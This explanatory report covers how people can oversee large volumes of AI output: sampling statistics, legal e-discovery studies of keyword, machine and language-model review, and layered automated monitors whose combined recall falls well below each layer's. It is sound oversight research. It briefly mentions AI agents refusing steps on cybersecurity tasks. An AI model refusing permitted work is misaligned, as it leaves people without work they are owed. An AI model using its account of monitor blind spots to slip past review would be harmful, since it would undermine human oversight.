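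Asking people to review fewer cases would save time, but how many a company can safely leave unreviewed depends on the AI system. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, in which an agent's less certain answers could go to a clinician. Two agents had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether people judge each case better when they see fewer.

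Filtering replies before people review them should help reviewers catch errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies, of which 1,000 are wrong. If a filter picks out 10,000 replies that include 800 of the wrong ones, the share of errors in what people read rises from 0.1% to 8%. Reviewers then have far less to read and find errors often enough to keep looking for them. But nobody reads the other 990,000 replies, which still contain 200 errors.

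## Checking a sample instead of the whole

People can estimate what share of those 990,000 replies are wrong by reading a sample that a computer picks at random, with every reply equally likely to be chosen. The share of errors in the sample is an estimate of the share among all the replies. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many replies people read, and hardly at all on how many there are in total.

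### How many items to read

Suppose an AI system has sorted a collection of letters by subject and misfiled 10% of them. A letter picked at random then has a 10% chance of being a misfiled one, whether the collection holds a million letters or a billion. By chance, some samples contain too many errors and others too few, but in a large collection this variation depends only on the error rate and the number of letters in the sample. The number to read is

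n = z²p(1 − p)/e²,

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At that confidence, about 95 of every 100 samples give an estimate within the margin. If nobody knows p, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 384.16, which MacEwan University's *Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion* rounds up to 385.

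In a small collection, the sample is a large part of the whole, so fewer letters are enough. Statistics Canada's *Survey Methods and Practices* adjusts for this by multiplying the initial sample size, n, by N/(N + n), where N is the size of the collection.

| Letters in the collection | Letters to read | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 370 | 3.7% |
| 1 million | 385 | 0.04% |
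| 1 billion | 385 | 0.00004% |

One person can read a sample of 385 letters, each 500 words long, in about 13 and a half hours. Sampling from a billion letters takes slightly more computing than sampling from a million, because the computer needs a complete list to draw from, but the reading takes the same time.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many letters, and a margin of one point takes 9,604 letters, or about 336 hours of reading. A margin of five points is too wide to be useful for a system that makes few errors. To measure an error rate of 1% to within 0.2 points, people would have to read about 9,500 letters.

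The margin of error covers only the error that comes from chance in which letters are sampled. If reviewers overlook 30% of the misfiled letters they read, a true error rate of 10% will look like 7%, however large the sample. Statistics Canada suggests it can be better to use a smaller sample and spend the savings on reducing other kinds of error. For the department, that might mean having people read fewer letters more carefully.

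### When the sample contains no errors

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons that a complication they have never seen can still happen. They recommended a rule now known as the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule works for n above 30.

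If reviewers check n random replies and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n. The chance that all n replies are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. If reviewers find no errors in 385 replies, the error rate is probably below 0.8%, which still allows almost 8,000 wrong replies in a million. To lower this limit to 0.1%, they would have to read 3,000 replies without finding an error. A single error in n replies would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

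*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule becomes too pessimistic when people combine several limits. Suppose one program reads letters and another summarises them, and each passes its own test of 3,000 cases without a fault. Adding their limits of 0.1% each gives a combined limit of 0.2%. But if the combined failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of both tests finding no faults would be only 5%, so the right limit is 0.1%.

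The same calculation shows how hard it is to find something rare. Suppose 1,000 of the department's billion documents, or one in a million, are important. People would have to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one important one. At the standard reading speed, that would take about 105,000 hours, or 52 person-years, and cost $4.2 million. On average, the sample would contain three important documents. If readers overlooked 30% of the important documents they read, they would need to read about 4.3 million documents to have the same chance of noticing one.

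Rare failures of AI systems are just as hard to find by sampling. *SCARCE* (2026) calls the cost of plain sampling prohibitive for an image classifier and infeasible for long conversations with a language model. It proposes narrowing the search in stages, using a score for how close each case is to failure. If each stage keeps the closest 10%, six stages narrow the search to the closest one in a million. The method works only as well as the score, which may miss a new kind of failure.

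### Reading more where errors are likely

Stratified sampling divides a collection into groups and takes a random sample from each. Suppose 900 million of the department's letters are typed and 100 million are handwritten, and the AI misfiles 1% of the typed letters and 30% of the handwritten ones. The overall error rate is 3.9%. A simple random sample of 1,000 letters would estimate that rate with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, but about 900 of the sampled letters would be typed, and few of those would be misfiled.

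Neyman allocation, a standard method that Statistics Canada describes, sets the sample from each group in proportion to

NₕSₕ,

where Nₕ is the size of group h and Sₕ is the standard deviation within it. For errors, Sₕ is the square root of p(1 − p), so it is larger for the handwritten letters. The method assigns 339 of the 1,000 readings to handwritten letters and 661 to typed ones. The margin falls to about 0.84 points, which would take about 2,000 letters with simple random sampling.

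The department then has to weight the results, because handwritten letters make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the collection. If people find 102 errors among the handwritten letters and seven among the typed ones, 10.9% of the sample is wrong. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the collection gives about 4.0%, close to the true rate.

The department wouldn't know the two error rates in advance, so it would need a small first sample to estimate them. A poor estimate would widen the margin but wouldn't bias the result.

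Pinterest uses a risk score to do something similar for individual items when it estimates, each day, what share of views on its platform go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a model's risk score. The system corrects for this uneven selection by dividing each result by the item's probability of selection, so an item with a 1-in-100 chance stands for 100 items. In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest weighted by views alone.

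Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus its margin) by 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score, because a few unlikely selections then dominated the estimate. Making the scores less accurate widened the intervals by up to 63% but left the estimates almost unbiased. Even with good scores, very rare violations give wide daily intervals, so Pinterest sometimes combines a week's results.

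People can also concentrate on items about which a model is unsure. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a letter is a complaint, Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, measure uncertainty as

u = 2 × min(p, 1 − p),

where p is the model's probability that the answer is yes. A letter with a probability of 50% has an uncertainty of 1, and one with a probability of 95% has an uncertainty of 0.1. The first is therefore ten times as likely to go to a human reader, and the department again has to correct for the unequal chances.

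A model can be confident and wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. One safeguard is to give every letter at least a small chance of selection. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this by mixing in some uniform sampling.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

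A language model can label far more items than people can, but labeling more items doesn't remove its bias. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations. About half of its violation labels are then false, even if it labels every item on the platform.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. For an average or a share, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator

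θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

The first term is the average of the machine's labels, f, on N items that only the machine has labelled. The second term is the average difference between the machine's label and the human label, Y, on n other items that both the machine and people have labelled. Subtracting the second term removes the machine's average error.

Suppose the department wants to know what share of its letters are complaints. A model labels a million random letters and calls 30% of them complaints. People and the model then both label another 1,000 random letters. Among these, the model wrongly calls 20 letters complaints and misses 60 real ones. It therefore undercounts complaints in this sample by (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% + 4% = 34%.

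The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets. In the example it comes to 1.7 points. If people had called 350 of the 1,000 letters complaints and the department had ignored the model, the margin would have been 3.0 points. People would have had to read about 2,900 letters to get it down to 1.7. The model doesn't need to label the whole billion either, because with a million labels the second term is already negligible.

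Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data for which they already had the correct answers. They needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. The reduction was proportionally much smaller in a study of health insurance, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. In every application, the interval from machine labels alone did not contain the true value.

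Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that, when machine labels are plentiful, the share of reading the method saves is about the square of the correlation between the machine's labels and the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb. In the complaints example the squared correlation is 0.68, so the method saves about two-thirds of the reading. A machine that scored everything exactly ten points too high would save as much reading as a perfect one, because the correction removes a constant error.

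To reach this saving, the department may have to multiply the machine's labels by a factor, λ, that gives poor labels less weight. When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels.

This tuning matters most for rare errors. Suppose one chatbot reply in 1,000 is wrong, and an automated reviewer flags 80% of the wrong replies, but only one flag in ten is correct. The squared correlation is then about 0.08, so the tuned method saves only 8% of the reading. Without tuning, people would have to read about seven times as many replies as they would without the reviewer. Treating the flagged replies as a separate stratum and reading more of them would work better, in theory saving 73%. But the unflagged replies still contain a fifth of the errors, at a rate of about one in 5,000, so a sample of a few thousand of them could easily include no errors.

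Zrnic and Candès combine both ideas by sampling where the model is unsure and correcting its labels. They report saving more than 80% of the human labels in some experiments. The average gains in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) are smaller. With its more expensive predictor, plain prediction-powered inference improved the intervals by 4.6%, a stratified version by 10.8% and Zrnic and Candès's method by 12.8%. With the cheaper predictor, the plain version made them 5.3% worse. Narrowing an interval by 12.8% is equivalent to saving about 24% of the human labels.

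More elaborate sampling methods don't always do better. Wu and colleagues update the model as human labels arrive and use it to choose the next item to label. On eight datasets, their method usually beat an earlier sequential one, but in comparisons with uniform sampling and plain prediction-powered inference, the extra adaptation sometimes reduced precision. A department without a statistician could reasonably start with a stratified sample.

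All these corrections also require the human labels to come from the same collection as the machine labels being corrected. If people label last month's letters to correct this month's machine labels, and the machine's errors have changed since then, the result will be wrong.

### What no sample can do

A sample can't prove that something, such as a letter reporting a death, is absent from the collection. If there is only one such letter, people who read a sample of half the collection have a 50% chance of missing it. Lawyers face the same limit when they sample the documents that a search has discarded.

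A sample cannot reliably catch a single catastrophic item. Suppose one reply out of a million tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. If reviewers read a random 1% of the replies, they have a 1% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, they would have to read 950,000 replies, and the customer might act on the advice before they reached it. A company worried about such a reply needs to check every reply before sending it, and at this volume the check has to be automatic.

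Reading a sample doesn't correct the items outside it. If 10% of a million replies are wrong, people who read 385 of them can correct about 38 errors, leaving more than 99,900 uncorrected. They may still find a common cause. If half the errors come from a refund rule that no longer applies, the company can correct the chatbot's instructions and search its records for other replies about refunds. Sampling helps less when every error has a different cause.

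### Errors that cluster

An accurate overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one language, source or period. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies, of which 5,000 are in Welsh, and 60% of the Welsh replies are wrong. Those 3,000 errors add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of 385 replies would include about two in Welsh, and nearly a third of such samples would include none of the Welsh errors.

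People would have to read 357 Welsh replies to measure the error rate in Welsh to within five points. Doing this for 20 large languages would take 7,700 readings instead of 385. Statistics Canada gives a similar example, a survey about a new park in two cities and a rural area. The sample grows from 768 people to 2,268 when the client wants a five-point margin for each area rather than only for the whole. Statistics Canada suggests accepting wider margins or combining groups. With a margin of ten points, 97 replies per language would be enough, or 1,940 in total.

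A company can also decide which groups matter most and read extra examples from them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing this with small but critical groups of AI transcripts, such as conversations about mental health crises.

Errors that cluster in time are easy to miss in a yearly sample. If a faulty update affects a chatbot for three days, a sample of 385 replies from the whole year will include about three from those days. A small daily sample works better. If the update makes 20% of replies wrong, reviewers who read 14 replies a day have a 95% chance of seeing an error on the first day. Reading that many takes about 170 hours a year at two minutes a reply. One error is a useful warning only if the chatbot rarely makes mistakes on other days.

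Sampling in clusters causes a different problem, because items in the same cluster tend to be alike. Suppose the department scanned its letters in boxes and checks every letter from a few boxes because that is easier than taking single letters from many. If a bad scan made a whole box unreadable to the AI, 50 letters from that box reveal little more than one would. Statistics Canada advises multiplying the sample size by at least two when nobody knows how strong this effect is, and says the factor can reach six or seven. The department would then need between 770 and about 2,700 letters instead of 385. The same problem arises when a company samples whole conversations rather than single replies.

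Clustering can also undermine the correction of machine labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a machine judge is more accurate on some parts of the data than on others, and offers a stratified version of its method. In prediction-powered inference, the correction is an average over the whole collection. If a model recognises every complaint in English but only half of those in Welsh, the corrected total will be about right, but the same small correction will leave the Welsh figure far too low. The department needs separate human labels for each group it wants to report on.

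## What legal document review shows

A random sample can measure how often an AI system goes wrong, but it does not find most of the errors. Lawyers usually need to find the individual items, not just estimate how many there are. In an American lawsuit, each side must search its own files and hand over documents that may be relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails, reports and spreadsheets. In the largest tenth of cases on Relativity, a platform that law firms use for this work, the median size grew from 700,000 documents in 2009 to 1.8 million in 2011, according to EDRM's *Workflow for Computer-Assisted Review in Relativity*.

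Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) warned in *Document categorization in legal electronic discovery* that the cost of discovery threatened to exceed the sums in dispute. *Where the Money Goes* (Pace and Zakaras, 2012), a RAND Corporation study of 57 large document productions by eight very large American companies, found that review took about 73% of the cost and collecting the files took about 8%. Lawyers have tried to reduce the amount of reading with keyword searches, then with machine ranking, and now with language models. Researchers have compared all three with human judgment, so discovery has the longest measured record of replacing full human review.

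### What keyword searches missed

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword searching in a real lawsuit. The defence had loaded almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, into an IBM system that could find any word or combination of words. Two defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for new searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

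The researchers then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain them, and the lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they came from. For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, average precision was 79%, but average recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, was 20%. The recall figure is an upper limit, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

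The searches failed because people write about the same thing in different words. Critics of an accident used that word, but people who might be to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation". One system appeared under five names, including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours searching the collection for its names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

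Adding words to narrow a search made it miss more relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each of five words, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing each one. If these chances are independent, a search that requires all five words will find, on average, less than 3% of the relevant documents.

The lawyers didn't notice the missing documents because they saw only what the searches returned, and most of that was relevant. The department's ten-page report could likewise include only 20% of the relevant material even if every reference in it were correct.

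### People compared with machines

Measuring recall requires someone to decide which documents are relevant, and reviewers often disagree. Roitblat and colleagues studied a company that had 225 lawyers review its documents to answer a request from the US Department of Justice. Two new teams reviewed a sample of the same documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives the overlap between the reviews, which is the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. Each new team had an overlap of only about 16% with the original review. Even when the same expert judged the same records twice, at different times, the overlap ranged from 60% to 81%.

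Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers. But they measured accuracy by agreement with the original review, and the new teams' results give little reason to treat that review as correct. The study is therefore good evidence that manual review is a weak standard, but weaker evidence that the software performed well.

In 2011 Grossman and Cormack compared manual review with reviews that combined people and software, using a better standard for judging accuracy. Their data came from a 2009 NIST evaluation in which teams searched 569,034 emails for documents on set topics and senior lawyers settled disputed cases. Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were relevant to any one topic. Across five topics, the combined reviews averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while manual review averaged 59% recall and 32% precision. In the combined reviews,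 people read about 2% of the emails on average.

The title of that paper says only that technology-assisted review "can be" more effective. This caution is justified because the comparison used the work of two strong teams, one from Cormack's university. A law firm with ordinary software and less experience might do worse.

### Technology-assisted review step by step

The most common form of technology-assisted review is a cycle.

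1. A senior lawyer defines what counts as relevant, and people label a first batch of documents.
2. A model learns which words tend to appear in the relevant ones and gives every unread document a score.
3. People read and label the documents with the highest scores.
4. The model learns from the new labels and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. People keep reading from the top until they meet a stopping rule, and discard the rest unread.

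Suppose a company has a million emails, 10,000 of them relevant. A model ranks the emails by likely relevance, people read from the top of the list, and half of what they read is relevant. They will find 8,000 relevant emails after reading 16,000, which takes about 530 hours at two minutes each. Reading all the emails would take more than 33,000 hours. As Cormack and Grossman point out, the amount of reading depends mainly on the number of relevant documents and hardly at all on the size of the collection. Another million irrelevant emails would add computing but little reading, as long as the model ranked them low.

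Cormack and Grossman developed a variant in which people label only a fixed number of documents, such as 2,000, and the model classifies the rest. This caps the cost of human review, but nobody checks the model's choices before the company hands the documents over.

The right recall target for a document review depends on the stakes and the cost, according to an article on statistical validation in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). Some lawyers treat a review as complete once it reaches a recall of 75% or 80%, which the article calls a misconception. It advises the parties to agree in advance on what they will measure and, where appropriate, on when to stop.

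Reviewers can also track how often they find a relevant email. If only five of the last 1,000 were relevant, finding each further one takes about 200 readings, or nearly seven hours. That time may be justified in a patent dispute worth billions but not in a claim for unpaid wages. But a falling rate doesn't prove that few relevant emails remain. The model favors emails similar to relevant ones already found, so it may rank a whole group of relevant emails low because they use different words, as the "air truck" papers did.

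### Testing the discarded documents

Lawyers therefore draw a random sample of the discarded documents and read it. The share that turns out to be relevant is called elusion. It gives an estimate of recall:

recall = F/(F + eD),

where F is the number of relevant documents the review found, e is the elusion, and D is the number of documents it discarded.

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. The *Journal of Technology Law & Policy* article gives an example in which a review of a million documents selects 100,000, of which 55,000 are relevant. A sample shows that 5% of the other 900,000 are also relevant. The review therefore missed 45,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, so its recall is only 55%.

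The estimate is also imprecise when relevant documents are rare. In another of the article's examples, a collection of 500,000 contains about 10,000 relevant documents. Reviewers read 1,500 discarded ones and find ten that are relevant. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 41% to 83%. Measuring recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample of the collection with about 385 relevant documents. If 2% of the documents are relevant, reviewers would have to read about 19,000 to find that many.

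The test can be useless for the department's billion documents. Suppose 1,000 of them are important and a review discards nearly all the rest. If people read 3,000 discarded documents and find nothing important, elusion (the share of discarded documents that are important) is probably below 0.1%. But 0.1% of a billion is a million, so the test can't show whether the review found all 1,000 important documents or none of them.

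A study by the law firm Redgrave found a different weakness, which is that the usual check of discarded documents can overstate how many relevant ones a team has caught. A team of 24 reviewed documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, using the cycle described above. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the check suggested the team had caught 100% of the relevant documents. An independent expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 from the whole collection of 45,004, which indicated that the team had caught 64%.

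The check missed the problem because it tested the software's ranking and not the reviewers' decisions. When a reviewer wrongly marks a relevant document as irrelevant, the document is left out of the set to be handed over, and the model is trained on the wrong label. Cameron concludes that a test has to cover people and software together. That means sampling the entire collection, including documents already reviewed, and having someone who wasn't part of the review assess the sample.

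### Why courts ask for a reasonable search

In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the first such approval by a federal court. He cited the research on accuracy and cost, and wrote that the method "appears to be better than the available alternatives". In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he added that courts shouldn't hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), he left the choice of method to the party doing the search.

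Courts could not reasonably require lawyers to find every relevant document, because no review method does. If manual reviewers find 59% of the relevant documents, such a rule would forbid manual review too. The last few documents are the most expensive to find, and the federal rules limit discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. A lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that it follows a reasonable inquiry. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, that rule has never required anyone to read every document.

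### Language models as reviewers

A lawyer can tell a language model in ordinary language what counts as relevant, without labelling thousands of examples. The model reads each document and returns a label, usually with an explanation and the passages it is based on. *Beyond the Bar* (Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this approach, gave GPT-4 the kind of written instructions that human reviewers receive. In a live case, GPT-4 reached 96% recall and 60% precision.

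Redgrave ran Relativity's language-model tool, aiR, on the same opioid documents as its team of reviewers. By the expert's judgments, aiR had a recall of 88% and a precision of 29%, compared with 64% and 39% for the team. Using aiR took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team took 1,123 hours.

Cormack and Grossman object that the comparison applied a different rule to each review. The company would have handed over everything aiR selected, but in the other review it would have handed over only documents that both the ranking software and the team selected. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same rule for both reviews.

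| Who makes the final decision | Recall with ranking software | Recall with aiR |
|---|---|---|
| The human reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97% | 88% |

The second row is less favourable to the ranking software than it looks. The 97% seems to come from counting all 34,409 documents the software gave reviewers, about three-quarters of the collection. aiR selected only about 10,000, by the study's figures. Cormack and Grossman's own method, which learned from 2,000 of the team's labels, roughly matched aiR.

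The table also suggests that human checking lowered recall. Reviewers who checked aiR's selections would have rejected about a third of the relevant documents it had found, but they would also have removed many irrelevant ones, which matters if the other side has to read them. The lower recall counts as harm only if we trust the judgment of one expert, who disagreed with the team about what was relevant.

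The expert also changed some judgments after Redgrave showed them aiR's reasoning on 151 close calls, all documents the expert had marked as irrelevant. The expert changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody can tell whether the expert corrected mistakes or was merely persuaded, because no second expert checked the changes. Redgrave also never tested whether aiR's reasoning could change the expert's mind about documents marked as relevant. That untested direction is the more worrying one for anyone who wants to use a model's explanations to help human reviewers.

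In a second study, published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, Redgrave's lawyers tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a closed case, using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Recall was 84% and precision was 85%. Including the documents that the tool labeled borderline raised recall to 96% but lowered precision to 58%.

These results may not hold in collections where relevant documents are rare. About 35% of the sample was relevant, and the tool wrongly selected about 8% of the irrelevant documents. If its error rates stayed the same in a collection where only 1% of documents were relevant, precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) would fall to about 9%.

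The study also found that the tool often couldn't tell which year a document came from, because it read only the document's text. For one issue limited to 2023, only 17 of the 93 documents it selected were correct. It also did badly with spreadsheets, forms and checklists. The test left out about 6% of the documents because they had too much text, too little or none. Newer models may do better, but they would still need to be given any date that isn't in the text.

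### What a document costs to review

Redgrave's team spent about a minute and a half on each document in the collection. At $40 an hour, that comes to about $45,000 in total, or $1 a document. Labelling 2,000 documents for Cormack and Grossman's method, at two minutes each, would cost about $2,700, or six cents for each document in the collection. The computing cost very little, since preparing the text took less than an hour, and training and running the model took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

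There is no comparable figure for aiR. Its subscription includes a certain amount of use and charges extra beyond that, but Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman the size of the allowance or the charges. The 18 hours of lawyer's time therefore show a large saving in labour, but the total saving is unknown. A buyer with millions of documents would need to know the price before choosing between the two methods.

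### Disputes about disclosure

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a lawsuit over the price of LinkedIn's Premium subscriptions, LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to reduce its files to 204,444 documents. It planned to let aiR, an AI review tool, decide which were relevant, with people checking samples from each category. On 30 June 2026 Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, refused the plaintiffs' requests that LinkedIn drop the keyword searches, run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees whose files it was searching, and disclose error rates, the number of human reviewers and elusion estimates (the estimated share of rejected documents that are relevant).

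Beeler treated aiR as another form of technology-assisted review, so the usual rules applied. The files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, and processing everything would have been disproportionate. To get the error rates, the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific gap in what LinkedIn had produced. ComplexDiscovery notes that this leaves an imbalance, since only the company that holds the discarded documents can measure how many of them are relevant. Because keyword searches were run before the AI review, aiR also can't find relevant documents that those searches missed. In Blair and Maron's study, searches missed the great majority of relevant documents.

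The order doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't decide whether a language model should make the final decision, because the plaintiffs never challenged that. Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, still calls it the first federal decision to accept a generative model in that role. A British tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. It found AI generally acceptable for assisting human review under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models could handle that case's complexity.

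Parties can agree to disclose more than a court would order. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, both sides agreed to share their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). Favro's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* describes a court order to hand over an expert witness's AI prompts, but that ruling covers only expert evidence. Prompts matter because a small change in how a lawyer defines relevance can change thousands of decisions.

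### What carries over to AI oversight

A company could use the same cycle to look for its chatbot's mistakes. People would label some replies as right or wrong, a model would rank the rest by how likely they were to be wrong, and people would read the highest-ranked replies first. The amount of reading would depend mainly on the number of mistakes, so the method could work for a hundred million replies as well as for a million. It should work best for mistakes that resemble each other, such as replies that apply the old refund rule. To measure recall, the company would need an independent judge to read a random sample of all the replies, including some that reviewers had already approved.

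Courts can accept limited disclosure partly because the other side can challenge the result. Plaintiffs know some of the events, have copies of some emails, and can question witnesses, so they may notice if an important exchange is missing. A chatbot's customers each see only their own conversation, so none of them can tell that the company's review missed 10,000 similar errors. A company that checks its own AI may also prefer not to find too much, and it has no opponent to challenge its review. An outside auditor with access to the items the review discarded could partly fill the opponent's role.

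Lawyers can measure recall once, at the end of a review, because the documents they search don't change. Each update to a chatbot can change the errors it makes, so a company monitoring one would have to measure recall again each time.

Missing a quarter of the relevant documents is often tolerable in a lawsuit because many of them contain the same facts, but missing a quarter of an AI system's replies that could poison a customer would not be. Discovery research measures success across a whole set of documents, so its results are weak evidence that a review will catch any particular one.

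Nearly all of this research also concerns yes-or-no labels. Lawyers already use language models to write summaries and chronologies, but Cameron knows of no comparable study of how accurate these are, and there is no simple answer key to test them against. Citations help only in part, since they show that the model looked at the right document but not that it understood it correctly, a point Cameron cites from Maura Grossman.

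## How automated review works

Companies that run AI agents increasingly use software to choose which of the agents' output people read, as lawyers do with documents. One pass by one model usually leaves people with far too much to read, so a review system often has several layers. A cheap filter checks everything and flags a small part of it. A stronger model checks the flagged items and dismisses most of them. A model then summarises each remaining item, and people read the summaries, opening the full text when they need to.

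### Four layers and a billion letters

Suppose the government department wants to find every letter that warns of a danger to life, and 1,000 of its billion letters do. The filter receives the text of each letter, with an instruction describing what to look for, and returns a yes or a no. The number of flags is

flags = N[πr + (1 − π)f],

where N is the number of letters, π is the prevalence of warnings, r is the filter's recall and f is its false positive rate. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter flags 900 of the 1,000 warnings and about a million harmless letters. Only one flag in 1,100 is correct. Reading all the flagged letters would take people 35,000 hours and cost $1.4 million. That is a thousandth of the cost of reading everything, but still more than the $1 million the report was worth to the department.

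Because these warnings are so rare, the workload depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Catching every warning would add only 100 flags, whereas lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900,000. A stricter filter would raise fewer false flags but miss more warnings, and later layers cannot recover those because they see only what the filter flags.

The cheapest filters only match words, so, like lawyers' keyword searches, they miss relevant text that is worded differently. Dubois and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents did worse than expected on cybersecurity tasks, partly because they refused some steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but reading the transcripts turned up clear refusals that contained none of those words. A small language model costs more to run than a word search but can recognise a warning in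 unfamiliar wording.

The second layer, a larger model, reads the 1,000,900 flagged letters. If it keeps 90% of the real warnings and 1% of the others, 810 warnings and about 10,000 harmless letters remain. People could read those in about 380 hours.

The third layer turns each of these letters into a summary of about 50 words, which takes 13 seconds to read instead of two minutes. Reading all the summaries takes 38 hours, plus the time for any letters people open. A summary saves much more time when the original is long. In four security incidents that Anthropic investigated, each run of the AI agent lasted about 10 to 34 hours. But a summary can leave out the one sentence that made a letter important. Suppose that happens to 40 of the 810 warnings, and people overlook a fifth of the rest.

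| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Warnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion letters | 1,000,900 letters | 100 |
| Large model | 1,000,900 letters | 10,810 letters | 90 |
| Summaries | 10,810 letters | 10,810 summaries | 40 |
| People | 10,810 summaries | 616 confirmed warnings | 154 |

Each layer keeps at least 80% of the warnings that reach it, but the whole system finds only 62%, because overall recall is the product of the shares that the layers keep (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80). A good result for one layer is therefore weak evidence about the whole system. Companies have focused their testing on the models that raise the flags. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review in its system, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

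### When two models make the same mistake

The second layer removes 99% of the false flags only if its errors are independent of the first layer's. That is, the large model must be no more likely to misjudge a harmless letter that the small model flagged than any other harmless letter. But some harmless letters are likely to mislead both models, such as one that quotes a newspaper report of a gas explosion in 1974 or describes a death in a novel.

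Suppose 200,000 of the million false flags are letters of this kind, and the large model accepts all of them. It still rejects 99% of the other 800,000, but people receive almost 209,000 letters instead of 10,810. Reading them takes about 7,300 hours and costs $292,000 instead of $15,000. The department should therefore measure the large model's false positive rate on letters that the small model has flagged. A rate measured on ordinary letters will probably be too low, since the small model has already removed the easy ones.

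When the second model reads only the letters that the first one flags, warnings that both would overlook cause no additional misses at the second layer, because they never reach it. Shared misses reduce the number of warnings found when both models read every letter and a flag from either is enough. Two models that each have a recall of 90% would together find 99% of the warnings if their misses were independent, but only 90% if their misses were identical. This design also roughly doubles the number of false flags, so it suits cases where a miss would do serious harm and people have time to check the extra flags.

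### The price of machine reading

A 500-word letter is about 667 tokens, so the billion letters come to about 670 billion tokens. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, and charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Prices vary and change often, so the figures here are round assumptions. A small model costs $0.20 per million tokens it reads and $1 per million it writes, and a large one costs $5 and $25.

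| Reader | Cost of reading a billion letters once |
|---|---|
| Small model | $133,000 |
| Large model | $3.3 million |
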